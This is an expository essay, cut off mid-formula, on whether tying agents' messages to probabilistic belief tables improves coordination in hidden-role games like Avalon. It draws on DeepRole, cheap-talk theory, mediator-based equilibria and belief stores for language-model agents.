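# Would grounding language in a shared belief state help AI agents coordinate?

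## The question, the game it came from and the terms it uses

DeepRole is a computer program that plays *The Resistance: Avalon*, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built it and described it in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019). Throughout a game, DeepRole keeps a table of probabilities for who is on which side, which a person can read directly. When people played with it on the website ProAvalon, they could chat freely, but DeepRole sent no messages and ignored theirs. In the paper's discussion, Serrino and colleagues said they would investigate whether the table "could also be used to ground language, enabling better coordination through communication."

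Grounding language means fixing what words mean by tying them to something other than more words. This proposal ties them to an agent's own beliefs about who is a friend and who is a spy. The hope is that agents whose language is grounded this way will work together better than silent agents, and perhaps better than agents whose talk has little to do with their beliefs. Researchers still use Avalon to study this question. In *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*, West and Fendt added one-way communication to DeepRole, so that it makes remarks to human players based on its internal knowledge. *AVCORP* (2026) uses five-player games to study how one player can detect deception in what the others say.

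### The rules of five-player Avalon

Avalon is a hidden-role game. The deal secretly assigns players to teams, and some players do not know who their teammates are. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also includes Mafia and Werewolf in this category, along with real-world cases such as a computer network in which an intruder controls some of the machines.

In a five-player game, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies, one of whom is the Assassin. The spies know each other. One Resistance player, Merlin, also knows who the spies are, while the two ordinary Resistance players know only their own roles.

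The game lasts up to five missions. For each mission, a player proposes a team of two or three people, depending on the round, and all five players vote on it openly and at the same time. The team goes on the mission if at least three approve. Otherwise the next player proposes a team, and the spies win if five proposals are rejected in one round. Each member of an approved team secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance players must choose success, but spies may choose either. The mission fails if anyone chooses failure, and everyone learns how many failure votes there were but not who cast them. The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Resistance wins unless the Assassin then correctly names Merlin, which gives the spies the win.

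Coordination means choosing actions that fit together so that the team does well, and it is measured by the team's results. The Resistance has three of the five votes, so its members could approve or block any proposed team by voting together, but they don't know who the other members are.

Between votes, players accuse one another and deny accusations, which game theorists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) defines it as claims that are not verifiable, not binding and not directly costly. "I'm Resistance" meets all three conditions, but a vote to approve a team is not cheap talk because it affects who goes on the mission.

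### Belief states, public and private

A belief state assigns a probability to each possible state of the hidden facts. In this version of Avalon, the hidden fact is which player has which role. Any of the five players could be Merlin, any of the other four could be the Assassin, and any of the remaining three could be the other spy, which makes 60 possible assignments of roles. DeepRole's table has one entry for each assignment, and every entry starts at 1/60.

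The public belief is the belief state of an observer who has seen only what all players have seen. A private belief is the public belief updated on what one player alone knows. The difference shows up as soon as a mission fails. Suppose players 1 and 5 go on the first mission and one failure vote comes back. Of the ten possible pairs of spies, three include neither player 1 nor player 5, and those three are now impossible. If the observer treats the remaining seven pairs as equally likely, player 1 is a spy in four of them, so the public probability that player 1 is a spy goes from 40% to about 57%. It's the same for player 5. Each of the other three players drops to about 29%. (A full calculation would also weigh how everyone had proposed and voted.)

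Now suppose player 1 is Resistance. Player 1 knows they didn't cast the failure vote, so player 5 must have. Player 1's private belief is therefore 100%, while the public belief is 57%. Player 1 can announce this, but player 5 can make the same accusation against player 1, and the other three can't immediately tell which of them is telling the truth.

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) defines the public belief as the probability of all the private facts given the history of public ones. Because it depends only on public information, every agent can compute it by the same procedure and get the same numbers. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) similarly defines an agent's private belief as the probability of the whole course of play given the part that agent has observed. To update either belief after another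 player acts, an agent needs some knowledge of how that player chooses actions. Copies of one program already have that knowledge, while agents that haven't played together before have to guess.

### What a sentence can be tied to

Researchers use "grounding" to mean several things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) count five, ranging from the link between a word and the thing it refers to, to the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other. For an Avalon player, it is enough to distinguish grounding in perceived objects, in planned actions and in beliefs. The sentence "I don't trust player 3," for example, expresses a belief.

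Grounding in perceived objects establishes that the sentence is about the person in the third seat, but it doesn't explain the word "trust", because loyalty is not visible. Grounding in actions gives that word some content, namely that the speaker intends to vote down any team that includes player 3 and would like others to do the same. SHRDLU, an early program Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, had both kinds of grounding. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, hand-written rules tied words like "red" and "block" to features of objects in a small virtual world, and "move" to an action the program could perform there.

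Grounding language in beliefs means defining a sentence's meaning by the belief it expresses and the change it should cause in a listener's beliefs. When a speaker accuses player 3 of being a spy, the sentence expresses that the speaker thinks this is highly probable, and hearing it should raise the listener's probability. Player 3 is a spy in 24 of the 60 possible assignments, and the speaker's level of suspicion is the sum of the probabilities it gives to those 24, which starts at 0.4.

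Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, worked out a version of this for sentences about what somebody else believes, such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." Their system translates the sentence into a logical formula. It then watches the player's moves and keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about the player's goals and beliefs, in which a hypothesis gains weight if it makes the observed moves likely. The probability of the sentence is the share of the weight that falls on hypotheses where the embedded claim φ holds:

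$$P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \,[\varphi \text{ is true in belief state } b_i]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

To test it, they showed people a figure searching a maze of locked doors for a gem and had them rate such sentences. The 100 participants' ratings correlated at 0.92 with the better of two versions of the model, against 0.64 for a rival model that scored each sentence by the true contents of the boxes. So people seem to read belief sentences in a graded way that depends on what the other person is doing. But no participant had to say anything to a teammate or act on what a teammate said.

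The readings lead to different conclusions when players have something to hide. Suppose Merlin says "I'm fine with player 3" and then votes for player 3, knowing that player 3 is a spy. The statement matches Merlin's vote but misrepresents what Merlin believes about player 3, so only the belief reading counts it as deception.

A listener can also learn from a speaker's choice of sentence, as well as from its literal content. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own, a good partner who gives the hint "these two cards are red" has chosen it over other hints, so the choice conveys information that the same hint given at random would not. When Foerster and colleagues had their agents take account of why a partner had acted as it did, the agents' beliefs about the hidden hands were 40% less uncertain than beliefs based on literal content alone.

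### What it takes for a belief state to be shared

"Shared belief state" can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, agents share a representation. Two agents may each keep a 60-entry table and fill it with different numbers, but "player 3 is a spy" refers to the same 24 entries in both tables. This is already useful because the agents can disagree about player 3 and still understand each other's claims.

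A stronger reading is that the agents hold the same probabilities. This is true of the public belief if they all run the same calculation on the same public record. Their private beliefs will still differ, as those of players 1 and 5 did after the failed mission.

In a still stronger sense of "shared", each party may know what probabilities the others hold. Players 2 and 4 might both be 90% sure that player 5 is a spy without knowing that they agree. If player 2 then proposes a team without player 5, player 2 can't count on player 4's vote. Theories of common ground deal with this kind of sharing, where common ground means what the parties to a conversation all accept and take one another to accept. The agents in Foerster and colleagues' work have it by design, because every agent knows the others' strategies and all of them receive the same random seed before play. The people who played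 with DeepRole in 2019 had nothing like that. DeepRole didn't show them its table of probabilities, and there's no reason to think its human teammates kept tables of their own.

*Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) makes a related distinction between static grounding, where a system takes the common ground as given, and dynamic grounding, where the parties build it by interacting and asking for clarification. It urges researchers to prioritize dynamic grounding because real situations often start without common ground. When every agent computes a public belief by the same rule, the grounding is static.

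### What talk can do between partners

In a game with no adversary, two partners face three boxes, one of which holds a prize. They each name a box at the same time and win only if both name the one with the prize. Beforehand, each partner privately learns that one box is empty, and the two learn about different boxes. If the prize is in box 3, for example, the first partner might know that box 1 is empty and the second that box 2 is. Each is left with two boxes that seem equally likely to hold the prize, so the first may well name box 2 while the second names box 1. If each first tells the other in one sentence which box is empty, both will name box 3.

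Partners who guess independently win this game a quarter of the time. Agreeing on a plan in advance can raise that to half, but no higher, because neither partner can be right more than half the time on their own information. If they can talk during the game, they always win.

This is cheap talk, and it works because neither partner has any reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one undemanding job to offer. If Sally wants the job that suits her ability, the employer can believe what she says about it. But if she wants the demanding job regardless, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. A spy in Avalon is in much the same position as Sally in the second case, because the spy wants to pass for loyal.

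Even between honest partners, theory does not guarantee that talk works. Farrell and Rabin note that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. They think this is absurd for people who share a language, because people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Artificial agents may have no usual meaning to start from, and grounding language in beliefs is meant in good part to supply one.

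### What changes when an adversary is listening

The Resistance wants to inform its own members without informing the spies, and anything said at the table reaches both. Carminati and colleagues show how much this can cost with a variant of matching pennies. Five players, one of them secretly an adversary, each pick 0 or 1 at the same moment, and the loyal team wins only if all five picks match. With no communication the team can guarantee a win 1 time in 16. Letting everyone talk in public leaves that figure exactly where it was: the adversary joins in as if loyal, waits for the discussion to end, and picks whichever number the others are less likely to choose. If each pair of players also has a private channel, the figure rises to 1 in 6. (The result assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power. Against a weaker one, encryption could turn public talk into private talk.)

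Public talk can help the loyal side even when an enemy is listening. In another of the paper's examples, two loyal players and one adversary vote to elect somebody, and the loyal side wins if the person elected is loyal. When the two loyal role cards are identical, the adversary can imitate a loyal player perfectly, and the loyal side wins at most two times in three. If the two loyal cards carry different labels, the loyal side can win every time. Everyone announces a label. The adversary has to copy one of the two loyal labels, since any other would expose it at once, and the player whose label nobody else has claimed must then be loyal. The labels play no part in the voting rules, but they give each loyal player private information that fits with the other's and that the adversary can't fake.

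Merlin has a different problem. The spies already know who the spies are, so Merlin's accusations tell them nothing new about the accused. But accusations that are too confident and too often right may reveal who Merlin is. Farrell and Gibbons use the term "subversion" for cases where a second audience makes honest talk with the first impossible. Their example is a firm that would be candid with investors if a potential competitor were not listening. They also show that a second audience can keep a speaker honest when the speaker is tempted to exaggerate to one listener and understate to the other, but Merlin doesn't get this benefit. An agent that read out its private beliefs would play Merlin very badly, so a belief-grounded speaker also needs a way to decide which beliefs to voice.

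### Three claims to test separately

If somebody built a talking DeepRole and it won more games than an ordinary language model, there could be several explanations. Keeping its beliefs in an explicit table of probabilities may help an agent choose better teams and cast better votes, even if it never speaks. Or communication may help, so that the same agent does better with the chat open than closed, whatever its messages are based on.

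A win rate alone can't separate these. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes an Avalon agent in which a language model handles the conversation while a separate probabilistic model tracks who is likely to be evil. If such an agent beats a plain language model, the advantage may come entirely from the probabilistic model. *QUACK* (2026) argues more generally that scoring agents in social deduction games only by outcomes makes it hard to tell whether their language is grounded in what they perceived and did.

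The last of the three claims is that belief-grounded talk helps more than other talk. This claim is the most specific to the 2019 proposal, and testing it requires the narrowest comparison. Both agents must have the same belief table and the same chance to speak, but only one bases what it says on the table.

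## How much communication could be worth in a hidden-role game

The natural measure of how much communication could help a team is the difference between its best possible win rate when members may send messages and its best possible win rate when they may not. Estimating this difference before building an agent that talks is useful because, if it is small, no way of grounding the messages will matter much. A large difference would mean that a version of DeepRole that talks could improve on the silent one.

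### When everyone is on the same side

The simplest case has no spies. Several agents share one goal, and each must act on its own partial view of the situation. Researchers call this a decentralized partially observable decision problem. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to it. At every step, each agent makes an observation, sends a message, hears what the others sent and then acts. They proved that when sending messages carries no penalty, no policy does better than having every agent report everything it has just observed.

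Full reporting does at least as well as any other policy, even one that involves silence or lies, because an agent that has heard everyone's observations can work out what each teammate would have said under the other policy and act exactly as it would have then. Full reporting also makes the team equivalent to a single agent with everyone's observations. This makes planning easier, reducing it from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as planning for one agent that sees only part of its world.

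The result applies only when all agents want exactly the same thing, remember everything, and know the same model of the world. Messages must also carry no penalty, arrive at once and without errors, and be able to convey a whole observation. Even then, communication doesn't help if every agent already sees the whole situation or if none of them sees anything, because they have nothing useful to report.

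Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, asked which language a team should use. If the agents' observations together reveal the full state and every message costs the same, the agents can do no better than to send each other their observations. This result fails when some messages cost more than others. For example, two robots trying to meet on a grid might then do better to send one coordinate than a full position. Goldman and Zilberstein include "the risk of revealing information to competitive agents" among the possible costs, and Merlin faces this risk.

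Both results are about sending observations, and a belief can carry less information than the observations behind it. Suppose two partners start out at even odds on whether player 3 is a spy, and later each tells the other "I'm 80% sure." They should stay at 80% if they reasoned from the same evidence, but move to about 94% if they had independent evidence of equal strength. They can't tell which case they are in from that sentence alone, so agents that report only their beliefs may gain less from talking than the theorem allows.

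Pynadath and Tambe also put a value on a single message. They compare the team's expected reward if the agent sends it with the expected reward if the agent stays silent, holding everything else fixed:

$$\Delta = E[\text{reward} \mid \text{send}] - E[\text{reward} \mid \text{stay silent}]$$

The agent should speak when Δ, minus any penalty for sending a message, is at least zero. That test still makes sense in Avalon, but the theorem about full reporting doesn't apply there because two of the five players want the team to fail.

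### A plan that the spies know

For games with hidden enemies, Carminati and colleagues define a hidden-role equilibrium. The Resistance commits to a strategy first, including how its members will talk. The spies know that strategy and choose their best reply to it. The value of the game is the highest win rate the Resistance can guarantee on those terms:

$$V = \max_{x}\,\min_{y}\; P(\text{Resistance wins} \mid x, y)$$

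Here *x* is a strategy for the Resistance and *y* a strategy for the spies.

This is pessimistic, but it fits how people play. Five friends can only agree on conventions before the deal, when the future spies are among them. Making the spies commit first would also defeat the purpose of the game, because the Resistance could then settle on a password the spies couldn't know. Every loyal player would say it at the start, and anyone who didn't would be a spy.

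The value is hard to compute directly because there is no limit to the conversations five people might have. Carminati and colleagues simplified the problem for games in which players can send private messages as well as public ones. They introduce a hypothetical trusted mediator who is always on the Resistance's side. They prove that it's enough to consider plans in which each loyal player privately tells the mediator everything they have observed, the mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and the loyal players follow the advice. This is close to full reporting in a team without enemies, except that the spies can lie to the mediator. Their lies are limited because a report that no loyal player could have made would expose them. This reduces the problem to a two-player game between the mediator and the spies, which standard methods can solve.

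Avalon has no mediator, but the players can simulate one if fewer than half of them are spies. They use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets people calculate something together while keeping their inputs secret. Each player holds a piece of the mediator's memory. Any majority can put the memory back together, while a minority learns nothing from its pieces. Two spies out of five can't read the memory or stop the calculation, except with a probability that the players can make as small as they like.

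### Matching pennies with five players

The earlier matching-pennies game shows how private channels help. The loyal side wins only if all five players, including the hidden adversary, pick the same number, 0 or 1.

Without talk, the loyal players can do no better than toss coins. Two of the 32 possible outcomes are all-match, so they win 1 time in 16. To see why nothing beats this, suppose the four loyal players pick 1 with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄. The adversary knows these and picks whichever number the other four are less likely to agree on. The loyal side's chance of winning is then

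$$\min\Big(\prod_i p_i,\ \prod_i (1-p_i)\Big) \;\le\; \sqrt{\prod_i p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\left(\tfrac14\right)^4} = \tfrac1{16}$$

because the smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, and *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter. Public talk can change the four probabilities, but not this limit.

With private messages, the players can simulate a mediator. In the solution by Carminati and colleagues, the mediator randomly draws one of twelve five-digit strings: 00000, 11111 and the ten strings in which exactly one digit differs from the rest. It then privately tells each player their own digit. If the adversary's digit is 0, six of the strings are possible, all equally likely. In four of them, one of the loyal players has the odd digit, so the loyal side has already lost. In the other two, the loyal players are either all on 0 or all on 1, and the adversary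 can't tell which. Whatever the adversary picks, the loyal side wins in one of the six cases.

No mediator can do better than 1/6 against an adversary who plays the digit it receives with probability 1/6 and the other digit otherwise. If the mediator sends everyone the same digit, the loyal side wins only when the adversary plays that digit, which has probability 1/6. If the mediator sends one player a different digit, the loyal side wins only when that player is the adversary (probability 1/5) and plays the other digit (probability 5/6), which also gives 1/6.

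In ten of the twelve strings, the mediator deliberately misdirects one player, betting that this player is the adversary. If the bet is wrong, the advice ruins a loyal player's game. The loyal side could win half the time if everyone knew who the adversary was, but even the best private talk in this game leaves it far short of that.

### A good plan can do without talk

Carminati and colleagues solved five-player Avalon exactly for several sets of roles. Without Merlin or any other special role, the Resistance can guarantee itself a 30% chance of winning.

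The players can reach that figure with a list. Three of the five players are loyal, so there are ten possible loyal trios. The missions need two, three, two, three and three people. The players write down three of the ten trios in advance and send the first one (or two of its members, when the mission needs only two) until a mission fails. Then they move to the second trio, and after another failure to the third. If the real loyal trio is on the list, at most two missions fail before the players reach it, and the Resistance wins. The chance that it's on the list is three in ten.

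This works without anyone speaking during the game. The players can agree on the list before the cards are dealt, and the three loyal players can then vote down any team that isn't next on it. Since 30% is also the most that the Resistance can guarantee with private channels, talking during play adds nothing to a good plan here. This makes sense because an ordinary Resistance player's only secret is that they're loyal, and a spy would claim the same.

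*The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) describes a similar gain in The Traitors, a game in which an uninformed majority, the Faithful, votes to banish players while the hidden Traitors coordinate among themselves. When the Faithful vote at random, the Traitors can vote together without being detected. If everyone agrees to vote for the person on their left, any Traitor who votes differently is exposed, and the Faithful win substantially more often. The rule carries no information about who the Traitors are. So if agents win more games once they can chat, they may only have used the chat to agree on a plan, without learning anything from each other about who is on which side.

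### What Merlin's knowledge is worth

Adding Merlin and the Assassin raises the value from 30% to exactly two-thirds. The Resistance can't guarantee more than that, because the Assassin can always pick one of the three Resistance players at random and find Merlin a third of the time.

*Mechanically Solving Avalon* (Ben, 2017), a post on a developer's blog, describes a way to achieve this. Everyone secretly writes on a slip of paper. Merlin writes down the three loyal players, the other two Resistance players write gibberish, and the spies write whatever they want. Someone shuffles the slips and reads them out. This leaves at most three readable lists, at most two of them false. The players follow one list until a mission fails, then switch to another. Two false lists can cause at most two failures, so the Resistance always wins three missions. Nobody knows who wrote which slip, so the Assassin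 learns nothing about who Merlin is and can only guess.

The solution by Carminati and colleagues replaces the shuffled slips with the mediator. Merlin privately sends the mediator the spies' names, the spies may send false lists of names, and the mediator decides who goes on each mission. In the computed equilibrium, the Resistance always wins three missions, and the Assassin then correctly identifies Merlin a third of the time.

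The Assassin makes secrecy necessary. As Ben points out, without an Assassin, Merlin could simply announce the loyal players, and the spies would lose even if both of them also claimed to be Merlin. With an Assassin, the Resistance still wins the missions after the same announcement, but the spies know which claimant is genuine, so they name Merlin every time and the Resistance loses the game. If Merlin's information reaches the others anonymously, the Resistance has a two-thirds chance of winning.

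The Resistance's win rate is its chance of winning three missions multiplied by the chance that the spies then fail to identify Merlin. Mordred is a spy whom Merlin can't see. Percival is a Resistance player who sees Merlin and the spy Morgana but can't tell which is which. The equilibrium win rates for five players break down as follows.

| Special roles | Resistance wins three missions | Spies then name Merlin | Resistance wins the game |
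|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | – | 30.0% |
| Merlin | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 66.9% | 38.7% | 41.0% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 50.0% | 44.4% | 27.8% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 90.5% | 38.3% | 55.8% |

In the row with two Mordreds, Merlin sees no spies and so knows no more than an ordinary player. If the team ignored Merlin's role, it would win three missions 30% of the time and lose a third of those games to the Assassin, leaving a 20% win rate. The actual rate is 27.8% because the spies don't claim to be Merlin in the equilibrium, so whoever privately makes that claim must be loyal. That cuts the possible trios from ten to six, and three attempts now succeed half the time. But the team has to send Merlin on every mission, which helps the Assassin. So a message can be valuable because it identifies a teammate, even when the speaker has no beliefs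 worth passing on.

All these values assume private channels. People at a table usually have only public talk, and nobody knows the value for that case. Carminati and colleagues leave open whether it can be computed in finite time. For the ordinary game with Merlin, though, it must lie between 20% and 66.7%. The Resistance can guarantee 20% without talking if it uses the list of three trios and Merlin behaves like everyone else.

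That lower figure gives a rough test of whether Merlin should talk. Suppose Merlin's public hints raise the chance of winning three missions from 30% to 60%. The hints beat the silent list only if the Assassin then finds Merlin less than two-thirds of the time. If the hints made winning the missions certain, that limit would rise to 80%.

### What DeepRole won without speaking

DeepRole played this game, including the Merlin and Assassin roles, and inferred each player's role only from proposals, votes and mission results. Serrino and colleagues report its win rates with copies of itself and with people on ProAvalon. Sample sizes are in brackets.

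| Player and company | Overall | As Resistance | As spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole with four copies of itself | 46.9% (7,500) | 34.4% (4,500) | 65.6% (3,000) |
| DeepRole with four humans | 60.0% (80) | 51.4% (37) | 67.4% (43) |
| Human with four humans | 48.1% (1,675) | 40.3% (1,005) | 59.7% (670) |

The large samples appear to count players rather than games. Their sizes exactly fit three Resistance players and two spies per game, which would make 1,500 games of self-play and 335 games among humans. Teammates win or lose together, so their results aren't independent. Counting by game gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points on the 34.4%, instead of the reported 0.7.

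DeepRole said nothing and ignored the chat, yet it did better in that seat than people who could use it. But the result rests on only 80 games, and DeepRole was lucky in its roles. It was a spy in 43 of the games, or 54%, while a player in a five-person game is normally a spy 40% of the time, and spies win more often. With the usual mix of roles, DeepRole's win rate would have been about 57.8%. That is still almost ten points ahead of the humans, with a standard error of nearly six points.

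The four humans in these games could still talk to one another, and their conversation may have led to better votes that helped DeepRole. The games therefore also don't show what would happen if no one could talk. The result suggests that DeepRole's judgment more than made up for its own silence.

### Why 66.7 minus 34.4 is not the value of talk

The Resistance can guarantee a 66.7% win rate with perfect private communication, while silent copies of DeepRole won 34.4% of the time. Communication may not account for the whole 32-point difference.

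The two figures measure different things. The 66.7% is a guarantee against spies who know the Resistance's strategy and respond as well as possible. The 34.4% is what DeepRole's Resistance players won against DeepRole's spies, who may have been easier to beat, so smarter spies could widen the gap between the figures. There is also no reason to think 34.4% is the best that silent players can do, and a better silent strategy would narrow the gap. DeepRole chooses its moves by counterfactual regret minimization, which improves a strategy through repeated self-play. Serrino and colleagues note that this method provably reaches an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not necessarily in games with more players.

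The rules for the fifth proposal in a round also differ. In the game that Carminati and colleagues solved, it goes ahead without a vote, whereas in DeepRole's version players vote on it and the Resistance loses if they reject it. This should make no difference to the 66.7%, because under the optimal plan a loyal player proposes a team within three turns and the loyal majority approves it. It could easily affect silent players, who don't know their teammates and may keep rejecting good teams, but nobody has measured by how much.

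The optimal plan also involves very little ordinary conversation. An answer to *If players are able to discuss strategy before playing Avalon*, a question on a board-game forum, describes such a plan, in which nobody accuses or defends anyone. Each player invents a secret phrase and derives a secret number from it for every other player. Each pair then uses those numbers in a public key exchange to create a shared encryption key. After that, everyone openly sends coded messages, in which Merlin names the loyal players and the others state that they are not Merlin. Carminati and colleagues say that people can't reasonably run protocols of this kind. Software agents could run one among themselves, but if DeepRole had used one on ProAvalon, the humans playing with it would have seen only meaningless characters in the chat.

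## Computing a belief state that people can read

If DeepRole were extended to talk to people, its table of 60 probabilities would be the obvious source for what it says. A statement based on one of those probabilities can only be as reliable as the probability itself, so it matters how DeepRole calculates that probability and whether its moves depend on it.

### How DeepRole fills in the table

As the game goes on, DeepRole takes each of the 60 role assignments in turn and works out how likely every player would have been to act as they did if that assignment were true. It multiplies the five likelihoods together, sets the result to zero if the assignment contradicts the public record, and rescales the table so that the entries add up to 1. Serrino and colleagues write this as

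$$b(\rho \mid h) \;\propto\; b(\rho)\,\big(1-\mathbb{1}\{h \vdash \neg\rho\}\big)\prod_{i=1}^{5}\pi_i^{\sigma}\big(I_i(h,\rho)\big)$$

Here *ρ* is an assignment of roles, *h* is the public history and *b*(*ρ*) is the starting probability of 1/60. The term in brackets is 0 if the history rules out the assignment and 1 otherwise. *I*ᵢ(*h*, *ρ*) is what player *i* would know at this point if the assignment were true, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that someone who knew this and followed the strategy *σ* would have made player *i*'s moves.

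Because of that last term, votes and proposals count as evidence even when they prove nothing. Suppose player 3 votes against sending players 1 and 5 on a mission, and that under DeepRole's strategy, Merlin rejects a team with a spy on it 90% of the time and an ordinary Resistance player rejects it 50% of the time (I made up these figures). If two assignments both make player 1 a spy and differ only in whether player 3 or player 2 is Merlin, player 3's vote alone makes the one with player 3 as Merlin 1.8 times as likely as the other. Something like this happened in a game that a human player recorded with commentary. As Merlin, the human kept proposing teams with no spies. The missions succeeded, but DeepRole was the Assassin and correctly named the human as Merlin.

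When a mission fails, multiplying separate likelihoods can give an impossible role assignment a nonzero probability. If an assignment makes everyone on the failed team Resistance, each of them would certainly have chosen success, so no player's likelihood is zero and neither is the product, even though somebody must have chosen failure. DeepRole removes such assignments by deduction. When presenting the work, Serrino and colleagues pointed out that poker programs can skip this step because every action in poker is public.

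### Where the strategies come from

The formula needs a strategy for every player, which DeepRole computes by counterfactual regret minimization. On each pass, the program compares what each possible action would have scored with what the current strategy scored. It keeps a running total of the differences for each action and shifts probability toward the actions with the highest totals. Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ distinct situations that a player could face, too many to search this way, so DeepRole looks only part of the way ahead and uses neural networks to estimate who would win from there.

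Each network takes the current proposer and the belief table as its input. Its win-probability layer then estimates the Resistance's chance of winning, *w*, under each of the 60 assignments. DeepRole weights those chances by the table to value a player's position:

$$V_i(I)=\sum_{\rho\in I} b(\rho\mid h)\;u_i(\rho)\,\big(2w_\rho-1\big)$$

The sum runs over the assignments that fit what player *i* knows, and *u*ᵢ is that player's payoff if the Resistance wins, positive for a loyal player and negative for a spy. With this layer, a network estimates 60 values instead of 300.

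DeepRole uses the strategies to work out what people's moves reveal, and uses the resulting table to choose its own moves. Anyone reading the table therefore sees numbers that the program acts on. This is harder to arrange with a language model.

### How well the table worked

Serrino and colleagues tested which parts mattered by comparing the full program with two reduced versions, one without the win-probability layer and one without either that layer or the deduction step. The full program was the strongest and the version missing both parts was the weakest. Both reduced versions lack the layer, so the difference between them is the effect of deduction. The published comparison shows which version would spread through a mixed population of players, so it ranks the three without giving a difference in win rates. The ranking suggests that a more accurate table makes a silent agent stronger,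 but all three versions had a table, so the comparison can't show how much weaker an agent would be without one.

The table also worked in games with people, although DeepRole had never trained on human games. When DeepRole played on the Resistance side with four humans and three missions succeeded, its probability for the true pair of spies rose quickly toward certainty. When three missions failed, it had often given a high probability to the wrong players. When Serrino and colleagues gave it records of all-human games from a Resistance player's viewpoint, its probability for the true spies also rose, and it rose faster in games with three successful missions.

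The all-human games are the better evidence, because DeepRole's choices couldn't have affected their outcomes. They also test the formula's assumption that every player follows the strategy DeepRole computed. People don't follow it, but they evidently played similarly enough for the inferences to be useful.

### A failed mission, by logic alone

The earlier example, in which players 1 and 5 go on the first mission and one failure vote comes back, shows what different players can conclude without any model of strategy. The vote rules out three of the ten pairs of spies. Each pair accounts for six role assignments, so 18 of the 60 entries in the table drop to zero. Treating the remaining pairs as equally likely gives these beliefs:

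| Who is reasoning | Pairs left | Player 1 is a spy | Player 5 is a spy | Each other suspect is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Player 2, if ordinary Resistance | 5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Player 5, if ordinary Resistance | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Player 2 can rule out the two remaining pairs that include player 2, and is then slightly more suspicious of everyone else than the outsider is, because there are still two spies but one fewer suspect. Player 5 can rule out four pairs and is certain that player 1 is a spy, but has no idea which of the others is the second spy. If player 2 or player 5 is Merlin, that player has only one pair left.

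### What is worth announcing

Suppose all five players are copies of DeepRole and one of them announces that player 1 has a 4/7 chance of being a spy. The other four learn nothing about the roles, because they saw the same mission, use the same strategies and have already calculated the same public belief.

Announcing a private belief of 3/5 would add nothing to player 2's statement "I'm Resistance," because any of the others can work out that player 2 would believe this if player 2 were an ordinary Resistance player. A spy could announce the same number just as easily. When player 5 says "I'm certain it's player 1," the only new information is also a claim to be loyal. Believing player 5's claim would leave three pairs, while believing player 2's would leave five. Merlin is the only Resistance player with anything to report beyond their own loyalty, and could narrow the pairs to one.

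Identical agents, then, can tell each other something new only by sharing private information. A shared belief table makes it clear what a message means, but it also makes many possible messages redundant. If an agent read out its public table after every vote, its copies would learn nothing, because they already have the same table.

This argument depends on everyone interpreting the record the same way. The people on ProAvalon had not calculated DeepRole's table, and they may have drawn different conclusions from the same vote. Hearing DeepRole's public belief could have helped them even though it contained no secrets. So talk based on public beliefs may help a team of people and agents even if it looks useless in self-play.

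### Beliefs for language models

A language model doesn't come with a table of its beliefs that has an entry for "player 3 is a spy." *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats belief as an engineering abstraction, meaning an evidence-based commitment that a system stores, updates and acts on. On that view, developers can build a belief state for a language model without settling whether the model believes anything in the human sense.

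The simplest way is to have the model write its beliefs down. In the system that Kostka and Chudziak describe in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent writes a private account of the situation before acting. A logic program checks the account for contradictions, and the agent gets up to three attempts to fix them. Kostka and Chudziak trace part of the idea of writing beliefs down to *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023), which they credit with showing that agents collaborate better when they reason about one another's goals.

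Written beliefs are easy to read, but they tend to leave out uncertainty. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) notes that a prose summary reduces a range of possibilities to one best guess. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes the same problem in agents' long-term memories, which store guesses from noisy evidence as facts. An Avalon agent might write "player 3 is a spy" after one suspicious vote and treat it as known for the rest of the game. Instead of a summary, *Agent-BRACE* has the model write separate short claims, each labeled with how certain the model is.

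Another option is to keep the beliefs outside the language model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses an inference program to maintain the probabilities and pass them to the model, much as the Avalon agent does in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, built a simpler store for nine-player Werewolf. Each public event changes the log-odds that a player has a certain role by

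$$\Delta = w \cdot d \cdot c$$

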